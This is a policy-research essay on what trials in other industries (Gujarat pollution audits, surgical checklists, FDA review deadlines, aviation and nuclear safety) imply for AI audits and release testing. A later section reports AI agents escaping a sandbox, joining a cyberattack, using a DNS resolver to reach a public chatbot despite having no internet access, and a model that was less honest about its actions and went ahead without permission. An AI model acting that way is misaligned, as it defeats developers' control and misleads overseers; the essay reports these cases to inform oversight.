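Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors risked losing a client if they reported high pollution, and a reputation for leniency could attract more clients. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably skipped some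 measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. About half, which the researchers picked at random, came under new rules:

1. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
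4. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

The researchers also sent the colleges to take readings at some plants under the old rules, where the auditors' reports were badly misleading. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

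Plants under the new rules looked worse in the audit reports, because their auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. But when survey teams measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A regulator who compared only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had increased pollution.

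The fall in pollution is less certain than the gain in honesty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and part of the estimated fall comes from several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little risk of a severe penalty, even if its audit was honest. This explanation fits the data well,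 but the trial did not test it because it did not vary the penalties.

The experiment also can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, because reported pollution jumped at these plants just when the bonus began and did not jump at the others. The other rules probably depend on one another. Paying auditors a flat fee from a central fund would do little good if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and assigning auditors by lottery wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

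### Surgical checklists and the Ontario mandate

A government can also require a practice and leave organizations to report whether they follow it. Surgical checklists are the best-known case. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity. In a 2009 study, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced it. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and the United Kingdom began a national programme within weeks of the study.

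From July 2010, Ontario made hospitals publicly report how often they used surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 of the province's hospitals in the three months before and after each introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in total in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

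Checklists may still be useful. The confidence interval for deaths (an odds ratio of 0.80 to 1.03) is compatible with a fall of about a fifth, which would be worthwhile for such a cheap measure. But it rules out anything like the halving seen in 2009, at least for hospitals like these. Neither the Ontario study nor the 2009 comparison had a concurrent control group. A general improvement in surgery would make a checklist look more effective than it was, however, so the lack of a control group can't easily explain a disappointing result.

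One possible explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. But hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than late adopters, and 97 of the 101 hospitals ran training or another special programme. The 2009 study may instead have overestimated the benefit. Ontario's patients also had much lower death rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

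Whichever explanation is right, a large gain at hospitals in a study poorly predicted what a mandate would achieve. If a regulator required AI developers to complete a checklist before each release and report their own compliance, it should expect reported compliance near 100% whether or not anyone did the checks carefully. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the state's SB-53 likewise relies on developers to disclose their own critical safety incidents.

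### AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI audits. Outside experts would use confidential information and interviews with staff to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The plan defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

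To keep auditors independent, they recommend accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" and explore ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies.

The Gujarat trial suggests that the last of these ideas should take priority. Under the old rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Auditors still misreported almost three readings in ten. An AI scheme that accredited auditors but let developers choose and pay them would closely resemble Gujarat's old system.

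Some American proposals would do roughly that. According to a fact sheet from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would have each large developer retain one or more government-licensed verifiers. Politico obtained another draft bill, which Anthropic had pitched to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Politico's report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the results. That condition would stop a developer from paying only for favorable results. But a developer that also picks its evaluator could hire a more lenient one the next year, and evaluators would know this.

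Even if a few large audit firms with reputations to protect behaved better than Gujarat's many small ones, they would probably still need oversight. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation helps, but they point out that concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably produced honest reports without oversight.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the closest match to the Gujarat design, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the work from industry fees. The fees would be opt-in, which could be a serious weakness. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year, and under the old rules the missing plants seem to have included some of the dirtiest. If AI developers can stay out, those with the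 most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

Re-checks would need some redesign for an industry with so few companies. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, independently of the others, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. But if a regulator repeated one in five complete audits of AI developers, a single false audit would go unchecked 80% of the time. Repeating a random sample of the tests within every audit would work better. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so the team repeating the tests would also need access to exactly the same version of the model.

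### Government evaluators inside companies

A government can also do the checking itself. In November 2026, two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

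With this arrangement, the developer would neither choose the evaluator nor control the evaluator's pay, which the Gujarat results support. But none of the trials tested long-term evaluators. OSHA's inspectors and Gujarat's auditors made short visits, and an evaluator who spends years with the same engineers may start to see problems as they do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

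Long postings also have an advantage, because a newcomer needs time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where a client's business is hard for auditors to learn. A reasonable compromise might be to post evaluators for a few years and have a separate team repeat some of their tests, though this is also untested.

| Design feature | What the trials found | AI proposals that include it |
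|---|---|---|
| Licensed or registered auditors | Gujarat's old system certified its auditors, and false reports were common | Great American AI Act draft; Anthropic's draft; the clearinghouse plan |
| An outside body selects the auditor | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat | The clearinghouse plan |
| Pay from a common fund | Part of the same package | The clearinghouse plan |
| A second team repeats some measurements | Part of the same package | Brundage and colleagues call for checks on audit quality |
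| Penalties for bad results | The plants facing the harshest penalties improved most, but the trial did not vary penalties | SAFE AI Act outline |
| Evaluators based inside the company | Not tested | SAFE AI Act outline |

The trials did not test peer inspection either, which is how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works.

Debates about auditing usually pay too little attention to penalties. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July 2026 version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fine developers up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If developers respond to penalties as Gujarat's plants apparently did, powers reserved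 for emergencies would give them little reason to fix lesser problems that an audit finds.

### Frequent harms and agreed limits

All of these studies dealt with things that people already knew how to measure. Gujarat had a legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could check the same chimney. Nobody has an agreed limit, or an agreed instrument, for the chance that an AI model will evade its developer's control, so even an honest auditor would have no measurement of it to report.

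The harms were also frequent. Arnold Ventures' figures imply that a typical workplace in the federal lottery had about 20 serious injuries over four years. Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the effect of inspections fell just short of statistical significance. A study of a handful of AI developers could not detect a change in the rate of catastrophes, but it could measure whether evaluators' reports were accurate. The Gujarat trial's clearest result was also about the accuracy of reports.

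Accurate reports reduce harm only if the company can act on them. Gujarat's plants could install or run equipment to clean their waste water. If an audit shows that an AI model sometimes deceives users, its developer may not know how to fix the problem and might have to restrict the model or delay its release instead.

The trial results apply best to audits that check narrow factual claims. An outsider can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it tested the version it released, and whether a second team gets similar results. A developer could pass such an audit and still have a dangerous model, but a regulator would at least know that the test results were real.

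## Checking claims about schedule pressure, and applying them to AI release dates

An accurate test result is of little use if a developer has no time to act on it. Critics often say that AI developers lack that time because a launch date or a rival's new model pushes them to release before testing is complete. This is a claim about production pressure, the pressure to meet deadlines, output targets or cost limits that competes with safety work. Researchers have tested similar claims in other industries, with mixed results.

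### Deadlines in accident inquiries

Inquiries into famous accidents usually find a tight schedule. The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster described the strain of NASA's plan to fly up to 24 shuttle missions a year, when it had flown only nine in 1985. Before Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA was aiming to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and managers had a screen saver that counted down to the date. A congressional committee that investigated Boeing's 737 MAX partly blamed the company's rush to compete with a new Airbus.

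These details are persuasive, but Perrow's complaint about accident investigators applies here too, since nearly every large engineering project has a deadline. If, hypothetically, 90 of 100 projects had tight deadlines and 10% of projects ended in an accident whether or not the deadline was tight, investigators would find a tight deadline in about nine accidents out of ten, although the deadlines caused none of them. A fair test would require knowing whether the 87 successful shuttle missions NASA flew between Challenger and Columbia had looser schedules. Even then, two disasters are too few to support a firm conclusion.

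An inquiry can find stronger evidence by tracing how a deadline changed a particular decision, for example by finding a memo in which a manager cancels a test to save a week. Such a memo is good evidence about that decision, but it doesn't show how often deadlines cause accidents.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The most relevant study with a comparison group concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs are safe enough to sell. Under a 1992 law, drug makers pay fees towards the reviews and the FDA aims to finish them by set dates. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the target as six months for priority drugs and, after a change in 1997, ten months for the rest. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in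 2001. The FDA is not legally required to meet the dates, but it promises to do so for 90% of new drugs.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were less safe. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs in this group later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs from the same period.

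Haste is one explanation. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so their approvals cluster near the deadline, and these drugs would have caused more problems anyway. If so, drugs approved after the deadline should cause problems at least as often as those approved just before it. The group of 216 mixes those late approvals with drugs that were easy to approve early, so the two percentages alone can't distinguish between the explanations.

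The FDA disputed the data, and a few errors could matter because the percentages correspond to only about 14 drugs and 6 drugs. If five of the 14 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 5%, and chance could plausibly explain the gap. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems later. They also saw signs that deadlines impaired the final deliberations. The follow-up makes the finding more believable, although a study by a separate team would have been a stronger answer to the FDA.

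Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn suggested that the FDA could complete reviews quickly and safely if it had more staff and less rigid deadlines.

Research on software supports the same conclusion. Kuutila and colleagues (2020), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the better studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. Software engineering is closer to an AI developer's work than drug review is, but lower quality in a software project is very different from a serious accident. Higher productivity might also free time for testing, if managers chose to use it that way.

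### Profit targets, debt and high prices

A company can be under pressure without a launch date. Stock analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and managers who expect to fall slightly short may look for a way to close the gap. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at firms that met or just beat the forecasts with rates at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably.

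Caskey and Ozel studied 868 firms, using 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to their summary for a general audience, reprinted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at 5% to 15%. In a firm with 10,000 workers, that would mean roughly 20 to 55 extra injuries a year.

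A surge in orders could lift profits and tire workers, which would produce some of this result without any managers cutting corners. But a surge should also cause injuries at firms that comfortably beat their forecasts, and those firms had fewer. Firms that only just reached their forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training. The study found only a correlation, but the pattern is hard to explain unless some managers traded safety for profit.

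Lack of money also seems to make workplaces less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates were higher when firms had more debt. Rates also rose after a firm unexpectedly lost cash and fell after it unexpectedly gained cash. Cohn and Wardlaw used several methods to separate the effect of money from other differences between firms. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries increased after companies broke the conditions of their loans, which gives lenders the power to demand cost cuts.

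*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a study of American metal mines, suggests that a company can become less safe when its product sells for more. It used changes in world metal prices, which an individual mine can't control. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. When a mine received more cash but its output did not become more valuable, injuries fell. A high price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but it also makes every hour of stopped production more expensive, and in these mines the cost of stopping mattered more.

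This is probably the most useful of the financial results for thinking about AI. A developer with billions of dollars from investors can afford more testing, but it also has more reason to skip testing if a week's lead over its rivals is worth a lot of money.

Outside scrutiny can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed. Those firms also invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's contract. Analysts may therefore make it harder for managers to hide cuts to safety, even if their forecasts also tempt managers to make those cuts.

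### Nuclear plants and airlines after deregulation

When many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. If commercial pressure always reduced safety, American nuclear power should have become more dangerous after this change.

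Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity.

The new owners sold power at market prices, so an unplanned shutdown cost them revenue. Many faults that endanger a reactor also stop it from running, so the owners had a commercial reason to prevent them. New managers may also have been better at the job, so the study does not isolate the effect of competition. It could not measure meltdowns either, but it does refute the claim that commercial pressure must make a hazardous industry less safe.

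Bier, Joosten and colleagues examined deregulation in American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power for the US nuclear regulator. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, they found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, and the long-term safety records of airlines and railways improved. They warned that rapid change could cause problems during the transition, especially if it brought staff cuts. Better technology could have improved those records regardless of deregulation, so they are weaker evidence than Hausman's comparison.

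Studies of individual airlines have produced conflicting results. In 1986, Devra Golbe found no clear link between profits and accidents, but in 1990 the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable American carriers, particularly the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents. The link is hard to measure because fatal crashes are so rare that an airline can have a poor safety record through bad luck, and because a crash can itself reduce profits.

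| Study | Pressure | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | Deadline for a review | More safety problems among drugs approved just before it | Correlation |
| Caskey and Ozel | Profit forecast just within reach | 5% to 15% more injuries | Correlation |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt and lost cash | More injuries | Correlation, approaching a natural experiment |
| Charles and colleagues | High price for each hour of output | More injuries | Natural experiment |
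| Hausman | Sale to owners in competitive markets | Safety improved | Natural experiment |

Harm seems most common when people are close to a specific target and can meet it by checking less or working faster. Commercial pressure in general has no uniform effect, and it can even improve safety when failures are expensive for the company that causes them. The claim about deadlines relies heavily on the drug research, because a profit forecast is only loosely similar to a release date.

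### How long AI developers test before a release

Public information about testing times is incomplete. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine some new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made testing faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with only simple tools.

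The two newspapers relied partly on unnamed insiders, but METR's statement came from the testers themselves. Together, these sources are good evidence that some testers at one company had little time, but they don't establish a trend across the industry. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, usually describe the tests but seldom include how many days testers had with the released version.

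Days are also an imperfect measure of testing. An automated system may run more tests in a day than a team once ran in a month, and a long period of testing may miss the failures that matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on tasks for long stretches. When staff began limited use of the model, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and might still have missed if run for more days. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

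Competition has also influenced the developers' written commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

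### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies can delay releases despite schedule pressure. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, a week before its planned launch. OpenAI's head of research said the company could not withdraw such a model later (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*). Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI also held back its GPT-5.6 models for weeks in 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity.

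The larger delays followed an accident in July 2026, when thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused training for two weeks from late July.

OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. It cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

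These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, a service that looks up web addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out, fixed previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

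During that second pause, OpenAI dropped a planned release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October. In internal tests, it had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

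The GPT-6.1 decision is the clearest evidence about release dates, because OpenAI had a date and gave it up after receiving poor results. The summer pause is weaker evidence. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect only later ones.

Liu also describes investors' disappointment with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% from one quarter to the next, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to keep going, which makes the pause more impressive if safety was the real reason. Some online commenters doubted that it was, and Liu notes that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a training run that has gone badly. The technical details OpenAI has since published make it less likely that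 safety was only an excuse, but they don't show how much each motive counted.

These cases show that one developer can delay training and releases at considerable cost, but not how often it does so when it should. Companies announce their delays, while a release that should have been delayed but wasn't may look like any other. Both training pauses also came after agents had escaped. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, so outsiders may get more cases to examine.

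### What a regulator could require

The evidence gives a regulator some reason to stop developers from committing to a release date before they have the test results. A developer could still plan for a certain month but would not promise the date to customers or investors until the model had passed. Waiting to announce the date would do little harm if testing went well, and staff who wanted a delay after bad results would not have to argue against a public promise.

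OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for something similar during training. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under such a rule, progress would depend on evidence instead of a schedule, although a company in a hurry could also rush the documentation.

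A minimum testing window, such as 30 days, would be easier to enforce. It would have prevented a one-week test like the one reported for GPT-4o. The window should start only when testers receive the version that the developer intends to release, and it should restart after any major change to the model. Otherwise a developer could hand over an early version, wait 30 days and release something different. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that part of the window should go to limited use under close monitoring, where unexpected failures could appear. But no study supports 30 days over 20 or 60, and developers might treat any minimum as the normal length.

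A regulator should be careful about setting deadlines for itself. The FDA's deadlines applied to its reviewers, not to the drug companies. If a government gave its evaluators 30 days to examine an AI model and allowed the release unless they objected, it could recreate the problem that Carpenter and colleagues described. It would be safer to let evaluators extend the review by naming the tests they still need to run, and to give them enough staff that they rarely need an extension.

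The financial studies also suggest that inspectors might check most closely for skipped tests when a release is unusually valuable, such as just after a rival's launch, or when a listed developer is close to missing a profit forecast. Higher penalties for harmful releases could also help, since competition seems less dangerous when failures are expensive for the company responsible. These are reasonable inferences from mines, factories and reactors, but nobody has tested them on AI developers.

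Nobody has shown that AI models with shorter testing periods cause more harm after release, or that a longer period would have prevented a particular incident. A simple comparison could even make longer testing look harmful, because developers will probably spend longer testing the models that worry them most, and those models may cause more incidents despite the extra testing. To make a fair comparison possible, a regulator could require each developer to record the planned release date, the date testers received the final version, the date of each result and any later change of plan. Those records would cost very little to keep, and they could support an experiment on deadlines inside a developer.

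## Deciding what made aviation and nuclear power safer

Airlines and nuclear plants have deadlines and profit targets too, yet both industries have become much safer over the past fifty years. This makes them attractive models for AI developers, but many things changed in each industry. Anyone who proposes copying one of these changes assumes that somebody has worked out which ones mattered.

### How much safer they became

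Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measure airline safety by the chance that someone who boards a commercial flight will die in a crash or an attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports their worldwide results.

| Period | One death for every | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings | 2.1 times |
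| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings | 1.7 times |

Air passengers' risk of death per boarding has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. But the latest figures depend on a handful of crashes. In the two groups of countries with the best records, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, and 123 of them were on a single China Eastern flight. Those countries had about one death per 80 million boardings, but without that crash the rate would have been about one per 400 million.

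Fortune (2025) cited the study after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025. That collision, a Jeju Air crash in South Korea a month earlier and an Air India crash in June 2025 killed more than 450 passengers. All three happened in countries from the two safest groups, where about a third as many passengers died in all of 2018 to 2022. A few years of fatal crashes can't show whether the long-term trend has changed, let alone why.

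American nuclear plants have had no meltdown since Three Mile Island, so people who track their safety count lesser events, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. These strain the equipment and give safety systems a chance to fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, puts the number at about 530 in 1985. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, lists 285 in 1988, 92 in 2000 and 48 in 2019. The trade site NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 19 for roughly the first half of 2026.

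Other recent measures are also good. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors got the regulator's top rating for 2025. Plants filed 165 reports of notable events in 2024, and the regulator selected 24 for closer study as possible accident precursors. Hunter's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes these numbers as close to historical lows.

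### The rival explanations

| Industry | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Jet engines replaced piston engines on major routes | Mostly the 1960s |
| Aviation | Ground-proximity warnings | Mid-1970s, with a better version around 2000 |
| Aviation | Confidential incident reporting in the US | From 1976 |
| Aviation | Realistic simulators and training in teamwork | Mainly from about 1980 |
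| Aviation | Collision warnings | Early 1990s |
| Aviation | The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group | From 1997 |
| Nuclear | Retrofits to control rooms and instruments | Mainly the 1980s |
| Nuclear | More operator training | Mainly the 1980s |
| Nuclear | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body | From December 1979 |
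| Nuclear | Consolidation under fewer, larger owners | From the late 1990s |
| Both | Changes in regulation, and growing experience | Throughout |

Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of government agencies all helped make flying safer, but doesn't say how much each contributed. For nuclear power, the Nuclear Energy Institute credits the utilities' safety cultures, the regulator, INPO and "risk-informed" rules, which direct attention to the equipment that matters most to safety. It may be right about all four, but an AI regulator can't tell from a list of causes which one to copy.

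### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year and the number falls by 7% every year. After five years, somebody founds a safety council that has no effect on this trend. After ten years, the industry has 48 accidents a year, and the council can truthfully report that accidents have halved over the decade.

A useful council would make accidents fall faster. If this one doubled the yearly improvement to 14% from the day it opened, the industry would end with 33 accidents a year instead of 48. The council would have prevented 15 accidents a year, but anyone who compared the first year with the last would credit it with preventing 67.

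The Commercial Aviation Safety Team set out to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80% in ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration later reported a fall of 83%, which it credited to new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. If the risk had been falling by 7% a year anyway, it would have dropped by 52% over the decade without the team. The team may account for the rest, but two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, the year before it began, so some of the improvement was probably regression to the mean.

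American nuclear plants achieved about four fifths of the fall in shutdowns between 1988 and 2019 before the regulator introduced its risk-informed system for overseeing reactors in 2000, so the system can't explain most of the improvement. Shutdowns fell by about 9% a year before 2000 and by about 3% a year afterwards. The system might still have helped, since plants had presumably fixed the easiest problems first, making further reductions harder.

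The Nuclear Energy Institute also tried to calculate the effect of risk-informed rules on the chance of damage to a reactor's core. Analysts ran the regulator's models of six types of plant with failure data from before the rules and then with recent data. The calculated risk was 2.7 to 6.8 times lower with the recent data, and the analysts called this the impact of risk-informed initiatives. But despite the complicated models, this is still a before-and-after comparison, so the result would also include any improvement in equipment reliability that came from better training, INPO or experience.

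### Comparisons that can separate the causes

A new safety measure is easier to judge if some organizations adopt it earlier than others, as with the VA's hospital programme. It also helps if the measure is expected to prevent only one type of accident. If every type becomes rarer at the same rate, something more general is probably responsible.

Ground-proximity warnings pass both tests fairly well. They alert a crew that is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually in cloud or darkness. Investigators call this type of crash controlled flight into terrain. The United States required the devices on large airliners from the mid-1970s, before many other countries did, and these crashes soon became much rarer at American airlines. It is hard to see why better engines would have prevented this type of crash in particular, and why they would have done so first in the United States.

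Even so, the devices weren't the only reason for the improvement. In the same years, American controllers got radar that warned them when an aircraft was too low. The early devices also measured only the height above the ground directly below, so they could miss a steep mountainside ahead. The better version checks the aircraft's position against a stored map.

Airlines that fitted the new version early may have been richer and more careful. Researchers can allow for this by also comparing other types of accident. If, hypothetically, aircraft with the device had 90% fewer crashes into terrain than aircraft without it, but only 20% fewer runway accidents, the airlines' wealth and care could hardly explain the whole difference in terrain crashes.

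Collision warnings are similarly specific, and their limits are clear. They don't include instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is very close to the ground, so the airliner's crew received none before the collision near Reagan airport.

Evidence for broader aviation practices is weaker. Crew resource management teaches pilots to share information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed studies of this training in 2001 and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better afterwards, but they could not determine from the studies whether it prevented accidents.

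Confidential reporting is harder still to evaluate. NASA has run the American system since 1976 so that pilots can report mistakes without going to the regulator that might punish them. Reports have exposed particular hazards, but the whole country got the system at once, which left no American airlines without it for comparison. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety either because, as in hospitals, a rise may mean that there is more danger or that people are more willing to report mistakes.

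IATA, the airlines' trade association, has run safety audits since 2003 and usually reports lower accident rates for airlines on its register. But an airline that expects to fail has little reason to apply, so the register would look good even if the audits changed nothing. A better test would follow airlines before and after they registered and compare them with airlines that registered later. IATA eventually made the audit a condition of membership, so some airlines that might not have volunteered also registered, and their records would be especially useful.

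Comparing countries also gives some evidence about what made flying safer. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and MIT News reports that deaths per boarding were 36.5 times as high in the worst group as in the best. Airlines in the worst group fly many of the same aircraft models, so aircraft design can't fully explain the gap. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because bad luck can put a country in the worst group. Yet the risk in the worst group also roughly halved, which suggests that some important causes operated across countries and that a safety institution in a single country is unlikely to be the main reason for the worldwide trend.

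### Reactor outages after Three Mile Island

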